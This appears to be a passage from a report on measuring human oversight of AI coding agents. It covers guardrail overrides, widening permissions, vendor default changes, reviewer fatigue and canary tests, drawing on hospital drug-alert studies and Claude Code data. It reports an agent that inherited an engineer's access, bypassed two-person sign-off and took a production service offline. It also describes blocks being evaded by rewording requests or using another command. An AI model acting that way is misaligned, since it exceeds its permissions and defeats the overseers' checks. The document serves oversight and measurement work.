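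That final signature lets the plant count hours of lost protection. Three bypasses of eight hours each add up to 24 hours, while a single bypass that a crew forgets to remove for 30 days adds up to 720. A firm that switches off a guardrail for a migration should likewise log when someone switches it back on.

Bypasses can also distort other indicators. In CCPS's *Process Safety Leading Indicators Industry Survey*, to which 43 companies responded, the indicators that respondents named as most effective included activations of relief devices and automatic safety systems. But a bypassed safety system can't activate, so a plant that bypasses more of them may see the number of activations fall. Similarly, a guardrail can't block dangerous actions while it is off, so a firm should read the number of blocked actions alongside the number of hours the guardrail was off.

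A few of the companies told CCPS that some of their sites had a history of linking reports to discipline, which may have discouraged reporting. Software that automatically logs a disabled guardrail avoids part of this problem, but a person still has to enter the reason and the compensating measure.

### How often doctors override drug alerts

Hospitals have measured overrides since at least 2000. When a doctor enters a prescription, software compares it with the patient's record and may warn of an allergy, a dangerous combination of drugs, or a dose too high for someone with weak kidneys. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors then read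 the patients' charts, and the share of overrides they judged medically justified ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

A higher override rate doesn't reliably mean worse decisions. Two of the reviewed studies, both by Wong and colleagues, covered alerts about kidney function in intensive care. In one, doctors overrode 97% of the alerts, and reviewers judged 87.5% of the overrides appropriate. In the other, doctors overrode 74%, but reviewers judged only 27% of the overrides appropriate. Each study set its own criteria for a justified override, so differences in strictness may explain part of the gap between the appropriateness rates.

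The type of alert matters too. In the study with the 27% figure, reviewers judged 94% of allergy-alert overrides appropriate. An overall average would have hidden this difference, so a firm should calculate override rates separately for each guardrail rule. Poly and colleagues suggest that hospitals start by revising the types of alert that doctors are mostly right to override, including allergy and duplicate-drug alerts. If people keep overriding a rule and are usually right to, the rule is probably badly tuned.

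Even a badly tuned system can give warnings that matter. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined 382 drug alerts from the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. Only 28 of the alerts (7.3%) were relevant to the patient's condition. Doctors overrode 355 alerts, and the reviewers considered 340 of those overrides (96%) justified. The other 15 overrides were of relevant alerts, so the medical equivalent of the catch rate was 13 out of 28, or 46%.

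The sample came from 20 alerts that doctors often overrode, so these figures don't describe the whole department. The reviewers also agreed only moderately about which alerts were relevant, and less about whether the doctor had responded well. Still, an organization could truthfully report that 96% of its overrides were justified while people ignored half of the valid warnings.

Park and colleagues also found that the computer log undercounted overrides. It classed 200 of the 382 alerts as overridden and the rest as heeded. The reviewers read the patients' records and counted a case as an override if the doctor cancelled the prescription but entered the same one again within 48 hours, which helped bring the total to 355. People who run agents can get around a block in a similar way, by rewording the request or letting the agent reach the same result with another command. A guardrail log should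 link each block to what the agent did next, or it will count these workarounds as successful blocks.

### Workload and repeated alerts

Doctors may override valid warnings because the alerts have worn them out, which is called alert fatigue. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards et al., 2017) tested two explanations for it. One is cognitive overload, where people receive too much information to pick out what matters. The other is desensitization, where they respond less to a given alert the longer they have been exposed to it.

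The researchers used records from January 2010 to June 2013 for 112 primary care clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of health centers in and around New York City. The records held about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The researchers calculated the share of alerts each clinician accepted and modeled how it varied with the number of patients and visits, how ill the patients were, the number of alerts per visit, and the share of alerts that repeated one the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

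For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder, so an acceptance rate of 20%, for example, would fall to 14%. Each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats went with a further 10% drop in acceptance. General workload, measured by the number of patients and visits, made no detectable difference.

For the median clinician, 26.2% of reminders and 31.8% of drug alerts were repeats. When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode 88% of its repeats for the same patient, compared with 52% when they had first accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. So a hundred overrides may reflect far fewer than a hundred separate decisions. A firm could report distinct overrides alongside the total, and count how many blocks a person encounters in one task.

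Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitization, but they had only six new reminders to follow. Only the flu shot reminder showed an early peak and then a decline, perhaps because patients had gotten the shot elsewhere by late in the season. They also cite an earlier trial by Embi and Leonard, in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. It is therefore too early to assume that people don't become desensitized to guardrails.

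The results are weaker for drug alerts, which resemble guardrail blocks more closely than vaccination reminders do. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so acceptance could hardly fall further. Repeated alerts were again linked to lower acceptance, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for other factors. The study was observational, and nobody judged whether individual overrides were justified.

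### Reading a sample of overrides

The stated reasons for overrides won't show whether a guardrail is badly tuned or people are careless. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, which covered 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals, found no documented reason for 37.7%. Poly and colleagues found that when doctors do give reasons, the most common are that they will monitor the patient and that the patient has tolerated the drug before. Someone would have to check whether the monitoring happened. Past tolerance can be good evidence about a patient, but "the agent ran this command last week" is weaker evidence about an agent, because the files or data it acts on may have changed.

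Someone therefore has to read a sample of cases. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of alerts about drugs that can damage the kidneys, offers a workable method. The researchers drew 300 overrides at random, 200 from the prescribers who overrode most often and 100 from the rest. One researcher compared each patient's record with written criteria, an attending physician reviewed each case, and a third person helped settle disagreements. The reviewers didn't know individual prescribers' override rates. They agreed almost perfectly, which suggests that clear criteria can make such judgments repeatable.

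Reviewing the people who override most often is a sensible way to look for problems, but the results don't represent everyone. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs*, a study of practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% of those overrides appropriate. To estimate a rate for the whole organization, a firm needs to sample randomly from all overrides or weight the results from each group of staff by that group's share of all overrides.

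Suppose the invented firm's guardrail blocks 1,000 actions in a month and people override 900 of the blocks. Reviewers read a random sample of 100 overrides. If they object to 5, the best estimate is 45 bad overrides, and the true number plausibly lies between about 15 and 100. The guardrail is mostly blocking harmless work and needs tuning, though someone should still look into the 5. If the reviewers object to 40, the override rate is still 90%, but the estimate is 360 bad overrides, with a range of roughly 270 to 450, and the firm has a serious problem with how people decide to override blocks.

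The reviewers should also read some of the 100 blocks that people accepted, because otherwise the firm can't estimate what share of valid blocks people override. That share was the most worrying figure in Seoul, but it doesn't measure whether bad overrides cause harm. Only five of the 23 studies in Poly's review examined that.

### Counting changes to the rules

The quickest way to reduce overrides is to loosen the guardrail. Suppose that 600 of the firm's 1,000 blocks come from a rule against deploying code to a particular internal service, and that people override every one. The firm drops the rule, and the next month the guardrail blocks 400 actions and people override 300. Overrides have fallen by two thirds and the override rate has dropped from 90% to 75%, but the agents still carry out the same 900 actions, 600 of them now without anyone deciding whether to allow them.

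Dropping the rule may still be right. Ancker and colleagues cite work by Simpao and colleagues, in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a hospital retired irrelevant alerts. The fall alone doesn't show that the pharmacists became more attentive. If the hospital had retired half its alerts, and pharmacists had always overridden those, the rate would have fallen from 93% to 86% even if they treated the remaining alerts exactly as before. The case for retiring an alert rests on evidence that it was irrelevant, so the invented firm would need to review a sample of the 600 overrides before dropping the rule.

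The firm should therefore log every change to a guardrail, with the date, the person who made it, whether it loosened or tightened the rule, and the evidence for it. It can measure the size of a change by running the previous month's actions through the new rule and counting how many blocked actions would now pass. In this example 600 would pass, and the firm should plot that number on the same chart as the fall in overrides. The firm could also keep running the old rule for a few months without enforcing it, to record what it would have blocked. Tightening a rule, by contrast, may raise overrides even though the agents are no more dangerous.

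Exceptions can disappear in the same way. If the firm decides that all migration agents may write to the production database, the billing team's exception is removed from the register, but its agent keeps writing to the database as before. A register of exceptions to Alaska Airlines' greasing schedule could likewise have stayed empty throughout. A user who writes an allow-rule can do much the same on a small scale, so the log should include those changes too.

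## Measuring how far an agent's permissions have widened

Allow-rules are easy to count in a settings file, but their number is a poor measure of what an agent may do. Suppose a developer replaces 40 rules, each for one named test command, with a single rule that permits any Python command. The agent can now do nearly everything she could do from her own keyboard, because Python runs whatever code it receives. A few lines of code can delete a folder, send a file to an outside server or start another program.

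Some rules are almost as broad but look harmless. One allows every use of "find", a utility that searches for files but can also run other programs. The security company UpGuard (2026) collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public code repositories, and found that 29% contained this rule. It also found that 14.5% allowed any Python command and 14.4% any command for Node.js, which runs JavaScript. Only 1.1% contained any deny rules. Developers normally keep these files private, so the sample may not be typical, and it is weak evidence about companies.

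UpGuard also says that Claude Code offers to write such a rule when a user keeps approving similar actions. The rule has to be loose enough to fit the next variation, so it may cover a command with any arguments. A tired user can then grant far more with one click than the current action needs.

Narrow rules can also combine into a broad permission. If one rule lets an agent run a named test script and another lets it edit files without asking, the agent can rewrite the script and then run it, which amounts to permission to run any code.

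The allowlist's effect depends on the permission mode. According to Anthropic, allow-rules have no effect in the mode that skips nearly all checks, so a team could have an empty allowlist and an agent with almost no limits. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends any rule broad enough to permit running arbitrary code and restores it when the user leaves that mode. A sandbox, which isolates the agent's commands from the rest of the machine or the network, also limits the damage a broad rule can do.

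A firm can measure breadth more directly with a fixed list of, say, 30 dangerous commands. The list should include several ways to do the same damage, such as deleting a folder with the delete command, through Python and through "find". Each month the firm counts, without running the commands, how many the current settings would allow with no further check. If the count rises from 2 in January to 21 in June, permissions have widened a great deal, regardless of the allowlist's length.

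### Measures of what agents may do and actually do

Suppose developers at the invented firm also replaced narrow rules with broad ones, so that its count of allow-rules fell. Its other records might look like this:

| | Month 1 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow-rules | 60 | 45 |
| Share of agent actions that no person reviewed | 98% | 98.5% |
| Irreversible actions that no person reviewed | 100 | 700 |
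| Permissions that no agent used in the past 90 days | 20 of 80 | 66 of 120 |
| Permissions over six months old that nobody has reconfirmed | 12 | 50 |
| Actions between human contacts, longest 1% of runs | Over 40 | Over 250 |

The share of actions that no person reviewed barely moved, partly because it was already high. It also combines actions that a classifier checked, actions that an allow-rule let through and actions that nothing checked. The firm should report these separately to show whether oversight tightened, as when a classifier starts checking actions that nothing checked before, or loosened, as when a person's review is dropped and nothing replaces it.

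**Irreversible actions.** Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only 0.8% of a sample of about a million tool calls made through the company's public API appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the invented firm's agents would have taken 800 irreversible actions in month 1 and 1,600 in month 6. If reviewers saw 700 of these in month 1 and 900 in month 6, the number that nobody saw rose from 100 to 700.

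Anthropic used its own model to classify the calls, and the model could not always distinguish real actions from simulated ones. A firm knows more about its own systems, so it can define irreversible actions more strictly. For instance, it might count an action as irreversible if staff could not restore the previous state within a day. Deleting a table would then count as reversible only if someone had tested the backup.

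A permission that no agent uses adds risk without saving anyone work, so it is usually the easiest to remove. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, inherited an engineer's elevated access. The agent bypassed the two-person sign-off for production changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

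The permissions to count include credentials and connected tools as well as allow-rules. A count of unused permissions can miss an overly broad rule, because an agent that runs one Python script a day counts as using a rule that allows any Python script. The firm should also compare what ran under each rule with what the rule permits. If the agent has run only three scripts in 90 days, a rule allowing only those three would be enough, provided the agent can't edit them.

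**Age of grants.** Users may not notice that some permissions last longer than others. According to Anthropic, when a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a shell command, that permission is permanent for that command in that project, but the equivalent permission for file edits expires at the end of the session. A firm should date each permission from its original grant, as with exceptions, and count those that nobody has reconfirmed. Keeping settings files under version control would supply the dates.

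**Length of unattended runs.** Anthropic measures the time from when Claude Code starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. A faster model does the same work in less time, so the number of actions between human contacts is a better measure. Wang and colleagues concluded from 695 documented incidents that people's options for responding to a failure depend on the amount of work an agent gets through before someone is next involved. Most runs are short, so the firm should track the longest ones. The percentile it tracks should not be too extreme, because with 1,000 runs a month, the longest 0.1% is a single run.

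### How far users have already gone

The largest published datasets on these questions come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and has an interest in people using it with fewer interruptions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands. 5% allowed any shell command outright, and another 43% had interpreter rules that were nearly equivalent. Permission checks were bypassed from the start in 25% of interactive sessions.

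Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a shell rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who had written a shell rule had written one that gave close to full access. If they are shares of the rule-writers, about 24% of active users had written such a rule. Anthropic also says "that share" was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks, but it is unclear which share it means. If it means the 49.5%, the share would reach 100% in about a year at that pace, so the growth would have to slow.

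Anthropic's February study examined how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds.

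The rise from 20% to 40% compares users with different amounts of experience, so it doesn't show that auto-approval doubled over any period. It may not show that individual users changed their behavior either. The data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start.

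A firm's overall auto-approval rate can also fall while each user's rate rises. Suppose a firm has 10 experienced users who auto-approve 40% of their sessions and hires 30 new ones who auto-approve 20%. If everyone runs the same number of sessions, the overall rate drops from 40% to 25% when the new users start, and it could stay below 40% for months while every user becomes more permissive. A similar effect may have influenced Anthropic's figures. The longest turns in its data became somewhat shorter after mid-January, and one explanation Anthropic offers is that the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. A firm should therefore plot auto-approval by month separately for people who joined at about the same time.

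*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, examines what agents can reach. It covers 177,436 publicly available tools that developers built for agents using the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to other software. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of downloads that went to tools that can change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65%. Among tools published by registered companies, that share rose from 21% to 71%. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, went from 41% to 50% of downloads.

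Downloads are a rough guide to use. Stein had download data for only about a fifth of the software packages and counted each installation as one use of every tool in the package. The figures may mostly reflect what developers were trying out. The study is also not wholly independent, because one of Anthropic's models sorted the tools. Human checkers agreed with 81% of the model's decisions about which tools could act.

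Stein points out that an agent's autonomy depends on how someone configures it, not on which tools it has. The trend therefore shows that agents can reach more, which makes the controls more important, but it doesn't show that anyone has loosened them. Stein also cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents limited how long they could run unsupervised, typically to at most ten steps before a person intervened.

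### Earned trust or drift

In February, Anthropic interpreted the rise in auto-approval mainly as growing trust and a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, they are still supervising, and requiring them to approve every action would add friction without necessarily improving safety. Data from Anthropic's own staff provide some support: between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

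The rise in interruptions is weak evidence that users are preventing harm, because the rate doesn't measure how many interruptions did so. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reasons were to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) and because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented harm. But the rate may also rise because experienced users set harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, or because longer turns leave more time to interrupt. An interruption also comes too late to stop an email the agent has already sent.

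Anthropic treats both more interruptions among experienced users and fewer interventions among its own staff as good signs. An indicator is not much use if a rise and a fall both support the same conclusion. The staff figure is more persuasive because Anthropic measured success alongside it.

By August, Anthropic was offering a different explanation for loose permissions, describing broad allow-rules as part of the same pattern as users approving nearly every prompt out of habit. This is close to the drift interpretation, and it appeared in an announcement of a product change that would replace most prompts with a classifier. Both explanations may be right about different people, since a developer who has read an agent's commands carefully can end up with the same settings file as one who approved them without reading.

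Good performance doesn't distinguish trust from fatigue either. Wang and colleagues found incidents in which supervision had lapsed while the system still performed as expected. Anthropic also mentions a third possibility. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time of the February study, so some people may have needed time to set it up the way they wanted.

### Three questions to ask about each widening

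The history of a particular permission often shows whether it reflects earned autonomy or drift, which usage totals can't show. The relevant questions are whether evidence that the wider permission was safe existed before someone granted it, whether the person who made the decision was entitled to accept that risk, and whether the organization could take the permission back.

The evidence has to be about the specific permission being granted. Ten approvals of a test command are some evidence about that command if somebody read it each time, but not about other Python programs. Who is entitled to grant a permission depends on who would bear the damage. A developer can reasonably accept a risk to her own test files, but not to a customer database that her agent can also reach.

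It is hard to judge whether a permission is reversible, because deleting a rule takes seconds but restoring the old practice may take longer. If a firm has moved its reviewers to other jobs, or a team has promised delivery dates that depend on unreviewed work, the firm may be unable to withdraw the permission in practice. It can find out by suspending the permission for a week. It should also ask whether staff could undo what the agent did while it had the permission.

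| Change | Evidence beforehand | Decided by someone entitled | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team lets its agent merge small changes after a month of checking every merge | Yes | Yes, if the team owns the code | Yes, while people still have time to review |
| A developer answers "don't ask again" about a command that changes a shared database | Weak | No | The rule is, but the changes may not be |
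| An engineer starts every session with checks bypassed to meet a deadline | No | Probably not | The setting is, if the deadline pressure ends |
| A software update moves sessions from manual approval to a classifier | The vendor's tests | Nobody at the firm decided | Yes, an administrator can set the mode |

The developer's and the engineer's changes look like drift, and the software update becomes drift if nobody at the firm ever examines it. The firm could track the share of each quarter's permission increases that met all three conditions, but it should weight each increase by the number of actions it affects. If 36 of 40 increases met the conditions, the unweighted share would be 90%, but the other four might account for most of the actions that are no longer reviewed.

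People can also fill in the answers after the change, so the evidence needs to predate it. Even then, passing doesn't prove a permission is safe. A team can check merges carefully for a month and still miss a problem that occurs twice a year.

### When the vendor changes the default

The software update in the table is Anthropic's switch to auto mode by default. The switch began on 14 August 2026 with new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through cloud providers were to follow later. On 22 October, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same three plans the following week.

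Anthropic had evidence for the change, including a test in which auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than people did. It also re-examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a production-level harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The flagged sessions weren't a random sample, and people who choose different modes may do different work. A firm would still need to decide whether the results apply to its own systems.

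The switch can sharply change a firm's indicators. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 sessions a week. Before the change, 700 start in Manual mode by default, 50 start in Manual mode because someone chose it, and 250 start with checks bypassed. Afterwards, the 700 start in auto mode. Claude Code may also ask people who chose another mode whether they want to switch, and the users behind 100 of the bypassed sessions accept. Oversight then appears to have collapsed if the firm tracks the share of sessions that start with human approval, which falls from 75% to 5%, but to have improved if it tracks the share that start with almost no checks, which falls from 25% to 15%.

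Other measures would shift too. The share of actions that run under an allow-rule would drop because auto mode sets the broadest rules aside, even though the settings files are unchanged. Runs would probably lengthen, since auto mode also prompts Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. Someone comparing September with July might wrongly conclude that developers had narrowed their allowlists and learned to trust the agent with longer tasks.

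To avoid this mistake, the firm should start a new series at the change and separate sessions in which someone chose the mode from those that used the default. Sessions with a chosen mode can then serve as a rough comparison group. If their runs lengthened too, the change in default is probably not the whole explanation. The log should record the mode for every action, because users can switch modes partway through a session. Claude Code also returns to asking for approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session.

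The chart needs more than one date because the change reached different plans and software versions at different times. Organizations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start in Manual mode unless someone chooses another mode. Smaller changes are also frequent. According to Anthropic's release notes, on November 6, 2026, Claude Code began asking permission for some uses of a program-lookup command, and on November 9 it stopped asking about tool calls made by add-ons called mods, even where a user had written a rule requiring it to ask. The firm therefore needs to log the software version with each action. It can also set the starting mode itself and change it only after its own review.

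## Reading review times and rejection rates, and testing reviewers

Even an organization that has greatly widened its agents' permissions usually sends some actions to a person for review, and it needs to know whether that person would stop a dangerous one. The rejection rates and review times in its logs seem relevant. At the invented firm, the rejection rate fell from 6% in month 1 to 3% in month 6, and the median review time fell from 40 seconds to 15. Both changes could mean that reviewers have become careless, but both also have innocent explanations.

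### What the rejection rate combines

Reviewers refuse two kinds of request: dangerous ones that they catch, and safe ones that they misjudge or refuse out of caution. Let *p* be the share of reviewed requests that are dangerous, *h* the catch rate, and *f* the share of safe requests that reviewers refuse. Dangerous requests make up a share *p* of the total and reviewers refuse a share *h* of them, which adds *p* × *h* to the rejection rate. Safe requests make up the other 1 − *p*, and reviewers refuse a share *f* of those. Therefore:

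rejection rate = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Suppose 5% of the firm's 2,000 reviewed requests in month 1 were dangerous, and reviewers caught 80% of these and refused 2% of the safe ones. They would have refused 80 dangerous requests and 38 safe ones, or about 6% of the total, and approved 20 dangerous ones. In month 6 they reviewed 3,000 requests, and very different situations could have produced the 3% refusal rate in the log.

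| | Month 1 | Month 6: better agents | Month 6: slacker reviewers | Month 6: some of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous share of requests (*p*) | 5% | 1.3% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Catch rate (*h*) | 80% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Safe requests refused (*f*) | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Rejection rate | About 6% | About 3% | About 3% | About 3% |
| Dangerous actions approved | 20 | 8 | 90 | 30 |

The best and worst cases have the same rejection rate, but the number of dangerous actions that got through differs more than tenfold between them.

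The rejection rate is even less informative when dangerous requests are rare, because it then measures almost entirely how often reviewers refuse harmless requests. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and reviewers refuse 2% of safe ones, they will refuse about 62 of 3,000 requests. If they stopped catching any dangerous requests, they would still refuse about 60.

The firm could learn more by having someone read the 90 refused requests. About 31 of them would be dangerous if the agents had improved, and about 60 if the reviewers had become less careful. But the firm still couldn't calculate the catch rate without also knowing how many dangerous requests the reviewers approved.

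Someone would therefore have to read a sample of the approved requests too. In a sample of 300, a careful reader would expect to find about one dangerous request if the agents had improved, and about nine if the reviewers had become less careful. A sample this size can distinguish the two cases only because the firm's agents make so many dangerous requests. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, the agents would make about three a month, and a sample of 300 approvals would probably contain none.

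Published figures for Claude Code have the same ambiguity. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 Anthropic reported 97%. If the company counted the same way both times, the rejection rate fell from 7% to 3%, much like the invented firm's. Users may have become more careless, the model may have proposed fewer bad actions, or the mix of people who still use prompts may have changed.

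Anthropic cited the fact that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents as evidence that approving commands has become a habit. The figure shows that people are willing to refuse Claude, but they could reject plans more often than single commands even if they read both with equal care. A plan contains much more to disagree with, and a user may reject one simply because she prefers another approach.

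### What review time adds

Review time is more useful when the firm compares it with how much there was to review. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents wears down the skills it requires. They propose several warning signs, including reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same and reviews that don't get longer as the agent's work becomes more complex.

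A third sign is a decline in how often reviewers disagree with the agent. Mitchell and colleagues call this an override signature, although it concerns refusals. It would appear as a falling rejection rate, which is ambiguous for the reasons described above. The decline is harder to explain innocently if it happens as requests become more complex, because a complex request has more places for something to go wrong. They also suggest tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. Their position paper doesn't test whether any of these signs predicts missed dangers.

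Suppose the invented firm splits its review times by the length of the request:

| Median review time | Month 1 | Month 6: probably harmless | Month 6: worrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 40 seconds | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| One-line commands | 25 seconds | 12 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Scripts of 40 lines or more | 90 seconds | 85 seconds | 17 seconds |

In the harmless case, reviewers still slow down for long scripts, and the overall median fell because the review screen improved and more requests are now short. In the worrying case, reviewers spend almost the same time on a script as on a single command, and nobody can read 40 lines of unfamiliar code properly in 17 seconds. Line count is a crude measure of complexity, so the firm might also use the number of files or systems a request touches.

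Review time also has to exclude the time a change spends waiting for a reviewer's attention. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output with AI. It covered 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before the changes join the shared code. By April 2026 the number of pull requests had reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load per reviewer had roughly doubled.

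The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. Yet AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to the merge. A manager could not tell from that figure whether people were reviewing AI code more thoroughly, because it includes hours when nobody was looking at the code. Some reviews may have been more thorough, since these pull requests also drew about 9% more comments than comparable ones, but He and colleagues attribute the delay to a bottleneck in human review.

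The company's equivalent of a rejection rate would not have revealed the decline in human review either. The share of pull requests that engineers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which would look like slightly stricter review. The share that reversed earlier changes stayed flat, and the researchers found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, though they caution that reversals miss many defects. Automated review replaced some of the lost human review, growing from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. The decline was clear in the share of pull requests with a written human comment, which any organization that keeps its review history can calculate.

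*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at the same question across open-source AI research projects on GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. This gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among people who run fleets of agents, the share fell below 30%. Part of that difference probably reflects who these people are and what they work on, because their share was only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use.

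### Why a long or busy review can still fail

Long review times on complex requests are only weak evidence that reviewers are checking carefully. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users about times when they had accepted an AI's work without checking it properly. The users mentioned skimming summaries, writing short prompts and watching YouTube while the agent worked, but no single sign was reliable. A short prompt could come from inattention or from a clear idea of the task, and a long exchange could be someone repeatedly telling the agent to fix whatever had just failed.

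The researchers then gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect that the provided checks didn't catch. In one, a billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

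Some of that difference may come from finding the defect, since fixing code takes time. The invented firm would have a similar problem if reviewers who refuse a request take time to write down why. The firm should therefore look separately at the time reviewers spend on requests they approve.

Confidence ratings did little to identify misses. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the misses that had a rating. Typing speed, cursor movement, and heart and breathing measurements didn't distinguish success from failure. But participants who fixed the defect spent more of the task not typing (62% of the time, compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that measures diligence by activity could rank them below those who missed the defect.

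Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases. But only 35 cases had targeted checks that produced evidence capable of exposing the defect, and participants misread that evidence in five of them. Many participants reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. A log could record all of these checks as thorough review.

One self-reported measure, thoroughness, was informative. Participants were more likely to have caught the defect when they felt more thorough than usual, although those who generally rated themselves as thorough were not measurably more likely to catch it than others. Comparing reviewers with their own past may therefore be more useful than applying a single standard to everyone.

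### Why people miss rare dangers

Reviewers can also miss a larger share of errors as agents make fewer of them. People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of trials containing a target from 50% to 1% and the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%.

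*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites studies that also found the effect in trained radiologists and transport security officers. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the prevalence of real targets well below 1% in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, searchers who rarely see a target look at fewer objects, decide sooner that nothing is there, and become less willing to report a target. They catch fewer real targets and raise fewer false alarms. In the firm's terms, *h*, *f* and review time would all fall, even if no reviewer had decided to try less hard.

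This makes the last column of the first table more plausible. In that column, the dangerous share of the agents' requests fell from 5% in month 1 to 2.5% in month 6, while the reviewers' catch rate fell from 80% to 60%. Weaker review cancelled out the whole benefit of better agents, and reviewers approved a dangerous action in 1% of all requests in both months. The experiments used letters and images, however, so it is uncertain how strong the effect is for people who read commands.

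Making reviewers take longer may not help. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that imposing a delay before people could answer failed to remove the low-prevalence effect. A firm that imposed a 30-second minimum would raise its median review time without necessarily catching more problems. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies and only one worked. They gave participants bursts of trials in which targets were common and told them whether they had been right, but this also raised false alarms.

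Becker and colleagues tested a version that would be easier to use at work. Participants searched for a letter T among L-shaped figures, with a T present in 10% of ordinary trials. For about half the participants, the researchers scattered 50 extra trials among the 250 ordinary ones. Each extra trial contained a T, and the screen showed its position after the participant answered. These participants found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, with no measurable rise in false alarms.

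In a second experiment, participants looked for either a T or an O. The improvement for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the extra trials. Later experiments suggested that the extra trials helped by making a target seem more common, and that feedback alone did not explain the benefit. If the same holds for agent requests, a firm that regularly plants fake database deletions may make its reviewers better at noticing deletions but little better at spotting an agent sending customer data to an outside server.

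### Measuring the catch rate with planted tests

Planted tests, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, measure the catch rate *h* directly because the firm knows which requests look dangerous and how many there are. Suppose the firm mixes 100 tests into month 6's 3,000 real requests. If reviewers refuse 80 of the tests, the true catch rate is plausibly between 71% and 87%. If they refuse 40, it is plausibly between 31% and 50%. These ranges don't overlap, so 100 tests are enough to distinguish between two explanations, better agents and less careful reviewers.

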